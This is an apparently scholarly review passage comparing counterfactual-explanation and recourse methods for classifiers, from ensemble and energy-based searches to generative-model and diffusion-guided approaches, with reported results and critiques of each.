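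Recourse that requires only a small change is still valuable to an applicant who would have repaid all along, because even a meaningless change corrects the mistaken refusal. A robust model, however, can fail to respond to a meaningful change. The robust image classifiers of Yeats and colleagues often kept the same prediction after small changes that altered the true class, and a robust credit model could similarly keep refusing someone whose finances had improved. Krishna and colleagues measure distance and the model's decision, but not whether the changed applicant would repay, so their results cannot separate bad advice that robust training removed from good advice that it made harder to follow.

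Leemann and colleagues come closer to measuring this, since they count recourse as non-adversarial only if the model's new answer is also correct. They found that more accurate models gave less adversarial recourse, but adversarial training seemed to raise the non-adversarial share only slightly. On COMPAS, every change found by the Carlini–Wagner attack was non-adversarial, and they concluded that the attack behaves like a recourse method there. If robust training improves the advice only slightly, a large increase in cost is hard to justify by that improvement alone, and lower accuracy could cancel it.

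The L2 distance is also a poor measure of effort. It gives a small change in someone's age the same weight as an equally small change in their savings, and it assigns a low value to a tiny adjustment of every variable even if nobody could carry it out.

### Searching where an ensemble is certain

A different search could instead make recourse more realistic by using what the model has already learned about its data. Schut, Key and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations By Implicit Minimisation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainties*, do this with an ensemble, a set of networks trained separately on the same task. They want a counterfactual to be realistic and also unambiguous, not a borderline case. They link realism to epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data and should be high for inputs unlike the training set. Ambiguity corresponds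 to aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the data and is high where classes overlap.

Let p(y|x′) be the average probability that the networks give to class y. Its entropy,

−Σ p(y|x′) log p(y|x′)

is high if each network is unsure or if the networks confidently disagree. It is zero when they all give one class a probability of 1. At that point the ordinary classification loss for the class is also zero, so Schut and colleagues need no separate penalty for uncertainty and simply raise the ensemble's probability for the chosen class.

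The search adapts an attack called JSMA. At each step it changes the variable with the largest gradient by a fixed amount, and it can change each variable only a limited number of times. It stops when the ensemble is confident enough or when it reaches the maximum number of steps. Users can lock variables that an applicant cannot change.

Schut and colleagues compared their method with JSMA and with the prototype search of Van Looveren and Klaise. The table gives IM1, the realism score based on autoencoders, and then the L1 size of the change. Lower is better for both.

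| Data set | JSMA attack | Prototype search | Ensemble search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer cell samples | 1.06 / 1.23 | 2.81 / 1.27 | 0.89 / 2.57 |
| Boston house prices | 1.50 / 0.72 | 2.55 / 0.73 | 0.85 / 1.47 |
| MNIST | 1.11 / 14.4 | 1.12 / 47.7 | 0.98 / 38.3 |

On both tabular data sets, the ensemble's counterfactuals scored as more realistic than the attack's but needed changes about twice as large. When Schut and colleagues tried to reproduce the prototype search's published scores, they got better ones on MNIST and worse ones on the breast cancer data. They left out IM2 because it gave similar scores to real data and junk data.

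The method depends on the ensemble's predictions being uncertain on unrealistic inputs, but a faint pattern that transfers between its networks can make all of them confident. The results on MNIST are consistent with this concern. Realism improved as the ensemble grew to about ten networks and then levelled off. Adding adversarial training improved realism further and made the changes to the input larger.

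### Energy-constrained counterfactuals

A counterfactual can look realistic and still misrepresent what a model has learned. Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, trained an ordinary network on handwritten digits and used three methods to turn a 9 into a 7. The network classified all three results as 7s with high confidence. One looked almost identical to the original, one looked like an adversarial example, and the third, produced by a separate generative model, looked much more like a 7. Since all three are valid counterfactuals, validity cannot show which best represents what the network has learned about 7s.

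Their method, ECCCo, uses the network's own scores to decide. The energy E(x′) of an input is minus the network's raw score for the chosen class, before the scores become probabilities. Low energy means that the network treats the input as a strong example of the class. ECCCo minimises

classification loss + λ₁ · distance to the original + λ₂ · E(x′) + λ₃ · Ω(x′)

The last term, Ω, comes from conformal prediction, which uses held-out data to decide which classes remain plausible for an input at a chosen error rate. Ω penalises unusual or ambiguous inputs, for which several classes remain plausible. A variant, ECCCo+, restricts the search to the main directions of variation in the data.

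To measure faithfulness, Altmeyer and colleagues generate examples from the classifier itself. They start from random inputs and repeatedly step towards lower energy, adding noise each time. A counterfactual's unfaithfulness is its average distance to these generated examples, and its implausibility is its average distance to real training examples of the chosen class.

They tested the method on ensembles of ordinary networks and of joint energy models, which learn both to classify and to generate examples of each class. The table gives the results for California Housing, a data set about house prices. The REVISE method searches inside a separate generative model.

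| Method | Ordinary ensemble: unfaithfulness | Ordinary ensemble: implausibility | Joint energy ensemble: unfaithfulness | Joint energy ensemble: implausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter search | 4.04 | 1.13 | 1.71 | 0.99 |
| Schut search | 4.00 | 1.15 | 1.59 | 1.10 |
| REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| ECCCo+ | 3.88 | 1.20 | 1.28 | 0.60 |

For the ordinary ensemble, ECCCo's counterfactuals were the most faithful and the least plausible. REVISE's were plausible but far from what the ensemble had learned about the class. For the joint energy ensemble, ECCCo+ was the most faithful and almost as plausible as REVISE. Good scores on both measures therefore depended on how the classifier had been trained.

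The faithfulness measure favours ECCCo, because the method lowers the same energy that guides the generated examples. It also measures whether a counterfactual is typical of what the model associates with the new class, not why the model made its original decision. On MNIST the differences were tiny. For a convolutional network, unfaithfulness was 0.249 for the Wachter search and 0.248 for ECCCo. ECCCo's counterfactuals were generally further from the original than the Wachter search's, so as recourse they would require larger changes.

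Appachi Senthilkumar (2024), in *Are Neural Networks Robust to Gradient-Based Adversaries Also More Explainable?*, a bachelor's thesis, applied ECCCo without the conformal term to standard and robust networks. Some searches stopped at the decision boundary. Others continued until the gradient almost vanished, to find what the network treats as a typical member of the class. These are the results for California Housing, where the attack could change each variable by up to 0.2:

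| Training | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Implausibility at the boundary | Implausibility beyond it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 85.7% | 21.7% | 1.67 | 2.36 |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.05 | 84.0% | 35.0% | 1.39 | 2.63 |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.1 | 81.0% | 57.2% | 1.22 | 2.88 |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.3 | 77.1% | 64.7% | 1.20 | 2.76 |

On the tabular data, robust networks gave more plausible counterfactuals at the boundary but less plausible ones beyond it. On MNIST, their counterfactuals were more plausible in both places, and implausibility beyond the boundary fell from 0.390 to 0.221 with the strongest adversarial training. Appachi Senthilkumar suggests that adversarial training on the tabular data moved the network's representation of a typical class member away from the real data. The benefit seen with images may therefore carry over only partly to tabular data.

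### Training with counterfactuals

If plausible and faithful recourse requires a suitable model, one can train the model for that purpose. *Counterfactual Training* describes a method that generates counterfactuals throughout training and penalises the model when they differ from real data. In each round, the program draws a set of training inputs, assigns each one a random new class and picks a real example x⁺ of that class. It then searches for a counterfactual x′ by gradient descent. Training minimises

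loss(x, y) + λ_div · [E(x⁺) − E(x′)] + λ_adv · loss(x_adv, y) + λ_reg · [E(x⁺)² + E(x′)²]

where E is again minus the model's raw score for the new class.

- The classification loss teaches the model to label ordinary inputs correctly.
- The divergence term lowers the energy of the real example and raises that of the counterfactual. The two effects balance once counterfactuals resemble real data.
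- The adversarial loss reuses half-finished counterfactuals. The program takes the latest point in each search at which no variable has changed by more than a set limit, and trains the model to give it the original label. This provides adversarial examples at almost no extra cost.
- The last term keeps the energies from growing without limit.

The method can also make a model rely less on variables that people cannot change, such as age. The program sets age in x⁺ to its value in x′ before computing the divergence term. For a linear model, the derivative of that term with respect to the new class's weight on each variable is that variable's value of x′ − x⁺. This is zero for age, so the term can only strengthen the model's reliance on other variables. The researchers prove that this lowers the relative weight on age if the classes are Gaussian with the same independent variation in each variable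 and at least one changeable variable helps to distinguish them.

The experiments compared the method with ordinary training on four artificial data sets, four real tabular ones and MNIST, using ECCCo to generate the counterfactuals. The table shows the changes on the real data. Its last two columns give costs when any variable could change and when age (for MNIST, the top and bottom rows of pixels) was held fixed.

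| Data set | Implausibility | Validity, any variable free | Cost, any variable free | Cost, some variables fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | no clear change | 99% → 68% | no clear change | no clear change |
| California Housing | −11% | 100% → 100% | +33% | −44% |
| Credit card defaults | −10% | 100% → 72% | −27% | +18% |
| Give Me Some Credit | −11% | 100% → 94% | +22% | −66% |
| MNIST | −6% | 100% → 100% | +41% | +35% |

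The largest gain in plausibility was on artificial data arranged in two circles, where implausibility fell by 59%. A second measure, which compares whole distributions, fell by 94% there and by 25% to 63% on the real tabular sets. Neither measure improved significantly on overlapping artificial clusters. Few searches reached the required confidence on that data, so the model had few finished counterfactuals to train on.

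The new models were also much more robust. The researchers attacked both the new and ordinary models with changes of up to 0.1 per variable, using single-step and 40-step attacks. On some data sets the ordinary models' accuracy fell almost to zero, while the new models lost much less. The new models' accuracy on unaltered data was mostly unaffected, but it dropped substantially on Give Me Some Credit.

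The researchers removed either the divergence term or the adversarial loss to see how much each mattered. Each improved plausibility and robustness on its own, although the adversarial loss alone gave mixed results for plausibility. The divergence term accounted for most of the gain in plausibility, and adding the adversarial loss helped further on Adult and MNIST. The full loss gave the most robust models, but on the two credit data sets it improved plausibility no more than a partial loss did. Of the methods used to generate counterfactuals during training, ECCCo worked best. REVISE often gave smaller gains and sometimes made counterfactuals less plausible, probably because its counterfactuals reflected its separate generative model more than the classifier. Since the final evaluation also used ECCCo, the gains may be smaller with other search methods.

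Robust training lowered the average cost of recourse by about 18% with fixed variables, but the results were inconsistent. With all variables free, average cost rose by about 2% across the nine data sets. The researchers attribute the increase on MNIST to the ordinary model's vulnerability to adversarial changes, which had a much lower cost than plausible ones. Cost also did not rise and fall with the model's reliance on age. On the credit card data, reliance on age, as estimated from gradients, fell from 0.20 to zero, yet the cost of recourse with age fixed rose. On Give Me Some Credit, reliance on age rose from 0.16 to 0.71, while that cost fell substantially.

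The drop in validity on Adult means that the search found no recourse for about a third of the cases, compared with 1% under ordinary training. The researchers reply that a search longer than their 50 steps would find more, and that recourse requiring very large changes is of little use. Some of the lost recourse was probably adversarial, since the method is designed to remove that kind. But the researchers measured plausibility by distance to real data and did not check whether people with the changed records would have earned more than $50,000, so it is unknown how much of the lost recourse was useful advice.

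## Searching inside a generative model

Counterfactual training makes recourse more plausible by changing the classifier. A hospital that wants to explain the classifier it already uses has to constrain the search instead. One way is to search only among inputs that a generative model can produce. The program encodes the original input as a list of numbers, changes these numbers by gradient steps until the classifier gives the chosen answer, and decodes the result.

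### REVISE

Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems*, wanted the closest input that gets the chosen answer and is also reasonably probable in the real data. Nobody can compute that probability exactly, so their method, REVISE, trains a variational autoencoder on the classifier's training data and searches over its codes z. Let G be the decoder, which turns codes into inputs. REVISE takes gradient steps in z to

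minimise loss(f(G(z)), y′) + λ · d(x, G(z))

where y′ is now the chosen class. This is the objective of Wachter and colleagues with G(z) in place of x′ and with λ on the distance. The search starts from the encoder's code for x and stops when the answer flips.

The decoder only approximates the data, and the search can end where the approximation is poor. For one credit card customer who a neural network predicted would default, REVISE returned a most recent bill of about 2,060 and a largest bill over the last six months of about 1,549, which is impossible because the largest bill can't be smaller than the most recent one.

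Joshi and colleagues also used REVISE to compare two classifiers of hair colour. The first was trained on photographs in which all the black-haired people were men and all the blond people were women, and the second on a less skewed set. The search changed black hair to blond and blond hair to black. According to a separate classifier, this also changed the person's apparent gender in 43% of cases for the first classifier and 17% for the second. Both searches used the same decoder, so the difference should come from the classifiers, and the counterfactuals revealed a spurious feature. However, an appendix swaps the descriptions of the two classifiers, which would reverse the result.

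### Why the code suppresses some changes

Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues (2022), in *Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals with Generative Models*, drop the distance term. With step size η and chosen class t, they repeat

z ← z + η · ∂f_t(G(z))/∂z

until the classifier's probability for t passes a threshold. Their preferred generator is a normalizing flow, an invertible network that turns random codes into realistic images. A flow's code has as many numbers as the image has, so encoding loses no information.

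The argument that this avoids adversarial changes rests on how a step in the code moves the image. Let J be the matrix of rates at which each pixel changes with each number in the code, and ∇f the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels. By the chain rule, the gradient in the code is Jᵀ∇f. A small step along it moves the image by approximately

η · JJᵀ∇f

whereas an ordinary attack moves it by η · ∇f. The matrix JJᵀ enlarges the step in directions where the generator's images vary a lot and shrinks it where they hardly vary.

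Suppose real images vary with a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 0.01 in another. A simple flow multiplies one number in the code by 1 and the other by 0.01. If the classifier's gradient is 1 in the first direction and 10 in the second, an ordinary attack moves the image mainly in the second. The search over codes multiplies the two gradient values by 1 and 0.0001, so it moves the image a thousand times as far in the first direction as in the second.

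Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, found that ordinary attacks point away from the manifold. They made images of the letters A to J from 1,000 fonts, with random shifts, rotations and other distortions, so they knew exactly which images were possible. When they attacked an image and then looked for the nearest possible one, they almost always got the original back. They suggest that a well-trained classifier's loss is close to zero on the manifold near a typical image, so the quickest way to raise the loss is to leave the manifold.

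Dombrowski and colleagues compared an ordinary adversarial attack with their search on a photograph of a face. Both raised the classifier's probability of "blond" to about 99%, but only their search visibly changed the hair. Their counterfactuals also tended to change the predictions of simpler classifiers, while the adversarial examples did not.

Flows need a lot of memory for large images, so Dombrowski and colleagues also use autoencoders and generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN trains a generator against a second network that learns to distinguish generated images from real ones. Autoencoders and GANs have shorter codes than flows and usually cannot reproduce a given photograph exactly, so the search starts from an approximate copy. If the copy lacks a faint pattern that the classifier used in the photograph, the counterfactual cannot show that pattern's role. *Clarity* (2022)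 obtains better images by training a new classifier directly on an autoencoder's codes, but those images explain the new classifier rather than the original one.

### Faint patterns that real data contains

The matrix JJᵀ suppresses changes that are rare in the data, which are not necessarily the changes people cannot see. Useful non-robust features vary between real inputs, so a good generator will reproduce that variation.

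In the data model of Tsipras and colleagues, random noise makes each weak feature vary about as much as the strong one, and all the features tend to move together because they depend on the class. A linear generator can reproduce these variances and correlations for the example with one strong and 400 weak features. To lower the score from 4 to 0, a search over the generator's codes lowers the strong feature by 0.79 and each weak feature by 0.06. The weak features then account for 60% of the flip, compared with 50% when the search minimises plain L2 distance, so following the data makes the search rely on them more.

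Researchers also use nearly the same procedure as an attack. *Semantic Perturbations with Normalizing Flows for Improved Generalization* (2021) encodes an image with a flow and searches for the change to the code, up to a fixed size, that most increases the classifier's loss. It treats this as a search for on-manifold adversarial examples. Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, use Dombrowski and colleagues' update to produce explanations and describe it as "in essence generating an adversarial example on the data manifold". Their digit images are still easy to read. In one, the classifier had mistaken a 6 for a 0, and the search corrected the prediction by lengthening the stroke at the top left.

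### Two experiments on the manifold

Such a search can return a readable change or an adversarial example, depending partly on how often the classifier misclassifies realistic inputs. Two experiments measured this error rate, and their results seem to conflict.

To find on-manifold adversarial examples, Stutz and colleagues encode an image of class y as a code z and look for the change ζ that

maximises loss(f(G(z + ζ)), y), subject to ‖ζ‖∞ ≤ 0.3

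Stutz and colleagues used the true generator for the printed letters. For handwritten digits, clothing and faces, they trained a separate generator on each class, so that a changed 8 always came from the generator for 8s and still counted as an 8. The attack found adversarial examples on every data set, though they were much harder to find than ordinary ones. Typical changes removed the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover. The attack succeeded less often against classifiers trained on more data, and they concluded that on-manifold adversarial examples are ordinary test errors.

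Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, trained a classifier to tell whether a curve crosses itself. A program draws each curve from a code and can check whether it crosses itself, so they could recompute the true class after every change to the code. The classifier was right on 98.75% of ordinary test images. They tried attacks of nine different sizes on the code, and the most effective lowered accuracy only to 94.8%. A barely visible attack on the pixels lowered it to 12.86%.

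| | Stutz and colleagues | Kindermans and Staats |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 250 to 40,000 | 66 million |
| Generator | known for letters, learned for the rest | known |
| True class after the change | assumed to stay the same | recomputed |

The results conflict less than they seem to. Both studies found on-manifold adversarial examples, and both found them harder to produce than ordinary ones. The amount of training data probably explains much of the difference in how common the studies found them to be, since Stutz and colleagues found that more data reduced the attack's success.

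A generator trained only on 8s can draw something that most people would read as a 3, but Stutz and colleagues would still label it an 8 and count it as an adversarial example. Kindermans and Staats object that this approach treats the classes as separate, although a handwritten 7 and 1 can look identical. The attack also worked on the printed letters, where the generator was exact, so its success cannot be explained entirely by the unrealistic images that learned generators sometimes make, though these may also fool a classifier.

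The errors that Kindermans and Staats found were mostly on hard cases. Of the classifier's ordinary mistakes, 53% lay so close to the true class boundary that a tiny change to the code could change the true class, compared with 6% of all images. Successful attacks on the code also tended to produce curves that people find ambiguous. Larger changes to the code changed the true class more often. A search for counterfactuals continues until the classifier's answer flips, so on this classifier it would probably end with a curve that really had gained or lost a crossing.

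Few hospitals could match these conditions, because they have far fewer labelled scans and must train the generator on them. Simple line drawings also probably contain few faint patterns that predict the class. Kindermans and Staats leave adding non-robust features to such data for future work, so their result does not show that a search over codes would avoid those features.

### Measuring distance inside the generator

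Changes of the same size to a code can have very different effects on the image. Pegios and colleagues correct for this with a method called Riemannian search, after the geometry of curved spaces, and Zaher and colleagues adapted it to image generators. The method uses the matrix JᵀJ to measure a change to the code by how much the pixels change, and it steps along (JᵀJ)⁻¹ times the gradient with respect to the code.

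The image then moves along J(JᵀJ)⁻¹Jᵀ∇f, the part of the pixel gradient that the generator can produce. The correction removes the rest of the gradient but no longer shrinks directions in which images vary little, so a faint pattern that the generator can draw stays at full strength. A flow can produce any image, so the correction would remove nothing and the search would follow the same direction as an ordinary attack.

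A variant measures the change in the classifier's internal features instead of the pixels. Zaher and colleagues argue that both versions can end at on-manifold adversarial examples, because pixel distance and the features of a standard classifier are poor measures of visible change. Their method, Perceptual Counterfactual Geodesics (PCG), measures distance with a robust network. A geodesic is the shortest path between two points on a curved surface.

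### Perceptual Counterfactual Geodesics

Let h_k(x) be the activations in layer k of the robust network and N_k their number. PCG gives a small change u to an image x the squared length

Σ_k (1/N_k) · ‖J_k u‖²

where J_k contains the rates at which the activations in layer k change with the pixels. A change is long if it greatly alters what the robust network computes. To measure a small change v to the code instead, PCG replaces u with Jv, the change that v causes in the image. Mathematicians call this pulling the metric back through the generator.

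PCG then looks for a whole path of codes z₀, z₁, …, z_T. The first is the code of the original image, say a cat, and the last starts as the code of a real image of the chosen class, say a dog. The energy of the path is

E = ½ Σ_i Σ_k (T/N_k) · ‖h_k(G(z_{i+1})) − h_k(G(z_i))‖²

Because the differences are squared, one large jump gives a larger total than many small steps covering the same distance. If one activation has to change by 10 over ten steps, changing it by 1 each time gives a sum of squares of 10, while a single jump gives 100.

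The search has two phases:

1. For 200 steps, both ends stay fixed and the codes between them move to lower E. The result is a smooth path from the cat to the dog. The classifier plays no part yet.
2. For 300 steps, the dog's end of the path can move too, and the search minimises E + λ · loss(f(G(z_T)), y′). The energy pulls this end towards the cat, while the classification loss keeps it in the class "dog". The weight λ starts at 0.0001 and grows fivefold every 50 steps.

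Every 50 steps in the second phase, PCG also re-anchors the path. It finds the point closest to the original that the classifier already classifies as a dog, makes it the new endpoint, and adds points in between to restore the path's length. The endpoint of the finished path is the counterfactual. With ten steps in the path, one image takes 3.4 minutes on a fast graphics processor, compared with 1.6 minutes for the search of Dombrowski and colleagues.

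### Results on animal faces

Zaher and colleagues tested the methods on photographs of cats, dogs and wild animals, using a GAN as the generator and standard networks as the classifiers. They used FID and its robust version to compare the counterfactuals with real images of the chosen class.

The semantic margin tests the class more directly. It uses the features of another robust network to find the 16 training images of the chosen class and the 16 of other classes that are nearest to the counterfactual. The margin is the average distance to the second group minus the average distance to the first, so a positive margin means that the counterfactual is closer to the chosen class.

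| Method | Flip rate | FID | Robust FID | LPIPS from original | Semantic margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVISE | 98% | 18.5 | 50.1 | 0.85 | −0.48 |
| Search of Dombrowski and colleagues | 92% | 23.5 | 46.7 | 0.93 | −0.14 |
| Riemannian, pixel distance | 96% | 12.9 | 37.8 | 0.61 | 0.03 |
| Riemannian, classifier features | 94% | 12.7 | 28.3 | 0.59 | 0.05 |
| PCG | 95% | 8.3 | 9.1 | 0.24 | 0.74 |

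The methods have similar flip rates but differ on the other scores. The four older methods have an ordinary FID of 12.7 to 23.5, compared with 8.3 for PCG, and a robust FID of 28.3 to 50.1, compared with 9.1 for PCG. The classifier assigned nearly all of REVISE's counterfactuals to the chosen class, but on average they were still closer to other classes.

These results show that a realistic generator does not by itself produce good counterfactuals, but they are weaker evidence about adversarial examples. An invisible change would have an LPIPS near zero, and the older methods scored between 0.59 and 0.93. Many of their images must have differed visibly from the originals, so distortion probably explains part of their poor robust FID. Zaher and colleagues describe distortions such as misaligned eyes and an unnaturally long face. They also had to write their own version of the Riemannian methods,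 which Pegios and colleagues had designed for autoencoders and tabular data. PCG's margin is uncertain too, since another of their tables gives 0.42 for what appears to be the same setting.

### Starting from a real dog

Zaher and colleagues say that their metric penalizes adversarial directions, but the formula implies the opposite. A robust network hardly responds to a small adversarial pattern, so adding one hardly lengthens the path, while visible changes lengthen it much more. If the generator can produce a cat that the classifier labels a dog, the path to that image has almost no energy and the image has a low classification loss. PCG's objective would therefore be lower for that image than for any real-looking dog.

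PCG probably avoids such images largely because of its starting point. It starts from a real dog and makes a short search towards the cat. The four older methods all start from the cat, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the metric from that of the starting point. Running the older methods from the same dogs, or PCG with the features of a standard network, would help to separate them. Zaher and colleagues compared robust and standard features for paths between two fixed images and found that the robust ones gave smoother transitions, but they did not compare them for the final counterfactuals.

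Another of their experiments suggests that the objective does allow very small flips. When they kept λ at 0.0001, only 37% of the counterfactuals stayed in the chosen class. Among images that stayed there under every setting tested, the average LPIPS from the original was 0.05 with this fixed weight and 0.21 with the usual growing weight. 0.05 is a very small distance for turning a cat into a dog, although the robust FID of these images was only moderately worse, at 14.9 against 9.5.

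The choice of starting dog matters less than one might expect. Zaher and colleagues ran PCG from 15 different dogs for each cat. Measured by LPIPS, the resulting counterfactuals differed from each other only about a fifth as much as random pairs of dogs do. But the energy pulls every result towards the same cat, so they would be similar anyway.

Starting from a dog can also make it harder to tell which features the classifier uses. A real dog differs from the cat in its ears, muzzle and fur, and the classifier may use only one of these. In principle, the others should return to the cat's form, since keeping them as the dog's raises the energy without helping the classification. This requires a long enough search and a generator that can change the ears without changing the muzzle. Otherwise the counterfactual includes differences that the classifier ignores, and the reader cannot tell which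 ones they are.

### A second network's idea of similarity

PCG explains a standard classifier but measures distance using a robust ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The ResNet has learned to recognise many kinds of animals, so a sensible-looking change from cat to dog may partly reflect the ResNet's features rather than the classifier's.

Zaher and colleagues also ran Dombrowski and colleagues' search on a robust animal classifier, which they made by further training the same robust ResNet-50. The search did not use PCG's metric.

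| Search and classifier | FID | Robust FID | LPIPS from original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dombrowski search, standard classifier | 25.4 | 39.7 | 0.89 |
| Dombrowski search, robust classifier | 13.2 | 16.6 | 0.41 |
| PCG, standard classifier | 8.5 | 9.4 | 0.23 |

Replacing the classifier with a robust one gave about three quarters of PCG's improvement in robust FID, so robust features greatly improve the images even without PCG's paths. In the second row, the classifier being explained has these features itself. PCG takes them from another network, so its good images are weaker evidence of what the standard classifier has learned.

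Robust FID and the semantic margin also depend on a robust network, but PCG did best on ordinary FID and LPIPS too, so the choice of scores does not fully explain its advantage. Zaher and colleagues warn that the robust network's features are reliable only for images similar to its training data. A metric learned from ImageNet may therefore work less well for medical scans, where a small, unfamiliar detail can matter most.

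Even a perfect measure of visible similarity would not show which features caused the flip. Photographs of real dogs contain both visible dog features and faint patterns that predict "dog". A good generator reproduces both, so they can change together as the path moves from the cat towards the dog. A standard classifier might respond mainly to the faint patterns, while a person looking at the counterfactual sees a new muzzle and concludes that it caused the flip.

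## Guiding a diffusion model with the classifier

The searches described so far change a code, which a generator then turns into an image in one pass. A diffusion model builds its image over many small denoising steps, so a classifier can influence the image at each step, a technique called classifier guidance. It can produce realistic counterfactuals for many kinds of photographs, but a standard classifier's gradients are usually not enough on their own. Every method in this family filters or supplements those gradients, and the filter may determine much of what the counterfactual shows.

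### How guidance works

Write x₀ for a clean image and x_t for the same image after t steps of noising:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

Here ε is random noise, and ᾱ_t falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as t grows. To go back one step, the program uses the network's noise prediction to compute the average μ of the possible slightly cleaner images, then draws one from a normal distribution with that average and variance Σ. Guidance shifts the average to

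μ + s · Σ · ∇ log p(y′ | x_t)

where p(y′ | x_t) is the classifier's probability for the chosen class and s sets the strength of the guidance. The justification is Bayes' rule. The log-probability of an image given its class is the log-probability of the image plus that of the class given the image, apart from a constant. The diffusion model supplies the gradient of the image's log-probability, and the classifier supplies the gradient for the class.

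To make a counterfactual, the program starts from a partly noised copy of the original, and many methods also penalise distance from the original at each step.

### Why standard classifiers guide badly

Standard classifiers are not trained on noised images. In *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers*, Vaeth, Kumar and colleagues (2025) trained two small networks to recognise women in CelebA photographs, one on clean images and the other on noised ones. The accuracy of the network trained on clean images fell to chance within the first quarter of the 400 noising steps. Its gradient also changed far more from one noise level to the next than the other network's did. Vaeth and colleagues call the network trained on noised images "robust", although they trained it on random noise rather than adversarial attacks.

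The usual remedy is to show the classifier an estimate of the clean image. If ε̂ is the diffusion network's noise prediction, rearranging the formula for x_t gives

x̂₀ = (x_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε̂) / √ᾱ_t

Suppose the two square roots are 0.8 for the image and 0.6 for the noise. A pixel of 0.5 mixed with noise of 1 becomes 1.0. If the network predicts noise of 0.9, the estimate of the pixel is (1.0 − 0.54) / 0.8 = 0.575, which is off by 0.075. Earlier in the process, when the square roots are 0.2 for the image and 0.98 for the noise, the same prediction error of 0.1 puts the estimate off by 0.49.

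With these estimates, the classifier trained on clean images stayed accurate at much higher noise levels. Its gradients also became steadier, though less steady than those of the network trained on noise. This method takes more memory because the gradient has to pass back through the diffusion network as well as the classifier. DiME, an earlier method, avoids the rough estimate by denoising the image completely before every guidance step, so its computation grows with the square of the number of steps.

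A classifier still responds to faint patterns when it is given a better estimate of the clean image. In *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022) guided a diffusion model this way with a standard ImageNet classifier and got images that hardly differed from the originals. The classifier was 99% confident that one barely altered photograph of a ladybird showed a weevil.

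### Cone projection

Their method, DVCE, takes help from a robust classifier. It noises the photograph halfway, to step 100 of 200, and at every denoising step computes two gradients for the chosen class: v from the target classifier and w from the robust one. If v and w are at most 30° apart, DVCE uses w. Otherwise it projects w onto the surface of a cone around v:

u = cos 30° · v/‖v‖ + sin 30° · w⊥/‖w⊥‖

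projected gradient = (u · w) u

Here w⊥ is the part of w at right angles to v. DVCE then rescales the result to length 1, so only its direction matters. It combines this with another rescaled gradient, which reduces the L1 distance to the original. Because u is 30° from v, a small step along u raises the target classifier's probability for the chosen class. The formula fails if v and w are more than 120° apart, because u · w is then negative and the step goes the wrong way.

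If the weak features all move together, the example with one strong and 400 weak features reduces to two dimensions, with the strong feature on one axis and the weak features as a group on the other. The full model has a weight of 2 on each axis, since 400 weights of 0.1 have a combined length of 2, so v lies at 45° to both. A robust model that uses only the strong feature has its gradient w along the strong axis. The direction DVCE uses is 30° from v towards w, which is 15° from the strong axis.

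Moving against this direction until the score falls from 4 to 0 changes the strong feature from 1 to −0.58 and each weak feature from 0.05 to 0.03. The weak features account for 21% of the flip, compared with 50% in the plain L2 search. The change is easier to read, but it understates how much the classifier relies on the weak features.

On photographs, the gradients of the two classifiers are much less aligned. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* reports that, across 100 images and 100 steps per image, nearly 98% of the gradient pairs were more than 60° apart. Two random directions in a space of 196,608 pixel values are almost exactly at right angles, so the gradients may be nearly unrelated.

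Because w⊥ is by definition at right angles to v, a small step along w⊥ does not change the target classifier's score, to a first approximation, although it may change the picture a great deal. If v and w are nearly at right angles, w⊥ is almost all of w. The viewer then sees features that the robust classifier responds to, while v, which may look like noise, flips the target classifier's decision. Networks are not linear, so the visible features may come to affect the target classifier over many steps, but the formula does not require this.

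Tests by Augustin and colleagues suggest the same. They varied the angle of the cone from 1° to 50° while keeping one standard classifier as the target. Up to 15°, the images often showed no features of the chosen class, and from 30° they all did. The visible features therefore appeared only as the robust classifier's share grew. The latent diffusion paper also compares DVCE's images with ones guided by the robust classifier alone, and concludes that the target classifier has little effect on DVCE's images.

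One result suggests that the target classifier has some influence. For the class "Granny Smith", the robust classifier produced the text-like marks described earlier when used alone. The marks were not visible when it helped to explain two standard networks, which had been trained on a larger set of photographs and may not have learned the watermark. But the marks could also have disappeared because the cone reduces the robust classifier's share of each step. Replacing the target with an untrained network would be a clearer test.

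The DVCE paper reports scores for a robust classifier, for which the method skips the projection. For standard classifiers, the paper shows only example images. The latent diffusion paper later tested DVCE on a standard ResNet-50 and reported a flip rate of 84%.

### Attacking through a denoiser

Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, use no second classifier. Their method, ACE, runs an ordinary adversarial attack but places a denoiser in front of the classifier. Let F(x′) be the image that results from adding a little noise to x′ and removing it with a diffusion model. ACE looks for the x′ that minimises

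loss(f(F(x′)), y′) + λ · d(x, x′)

1. Add noise to the current image, up to step 5 of 50 for small face photographs, and denoise it.
2. Compute the classifier's loss on the denoised image, and pass the gradient back through all the denoising steps.
3. Take an attack step along this gradient. Repeat the first three steps 50 times.
4. Mark the regions where the result differs most from the original photograph.
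5. Noise the result again and denoise it, pasting in an equally noised copy of the original outside the marked regions at every step. This restores everything outside those regions.

The attack can lower the loss only through changes that the denoiser does not erase. The diffusion model receives no information about the chosen class.

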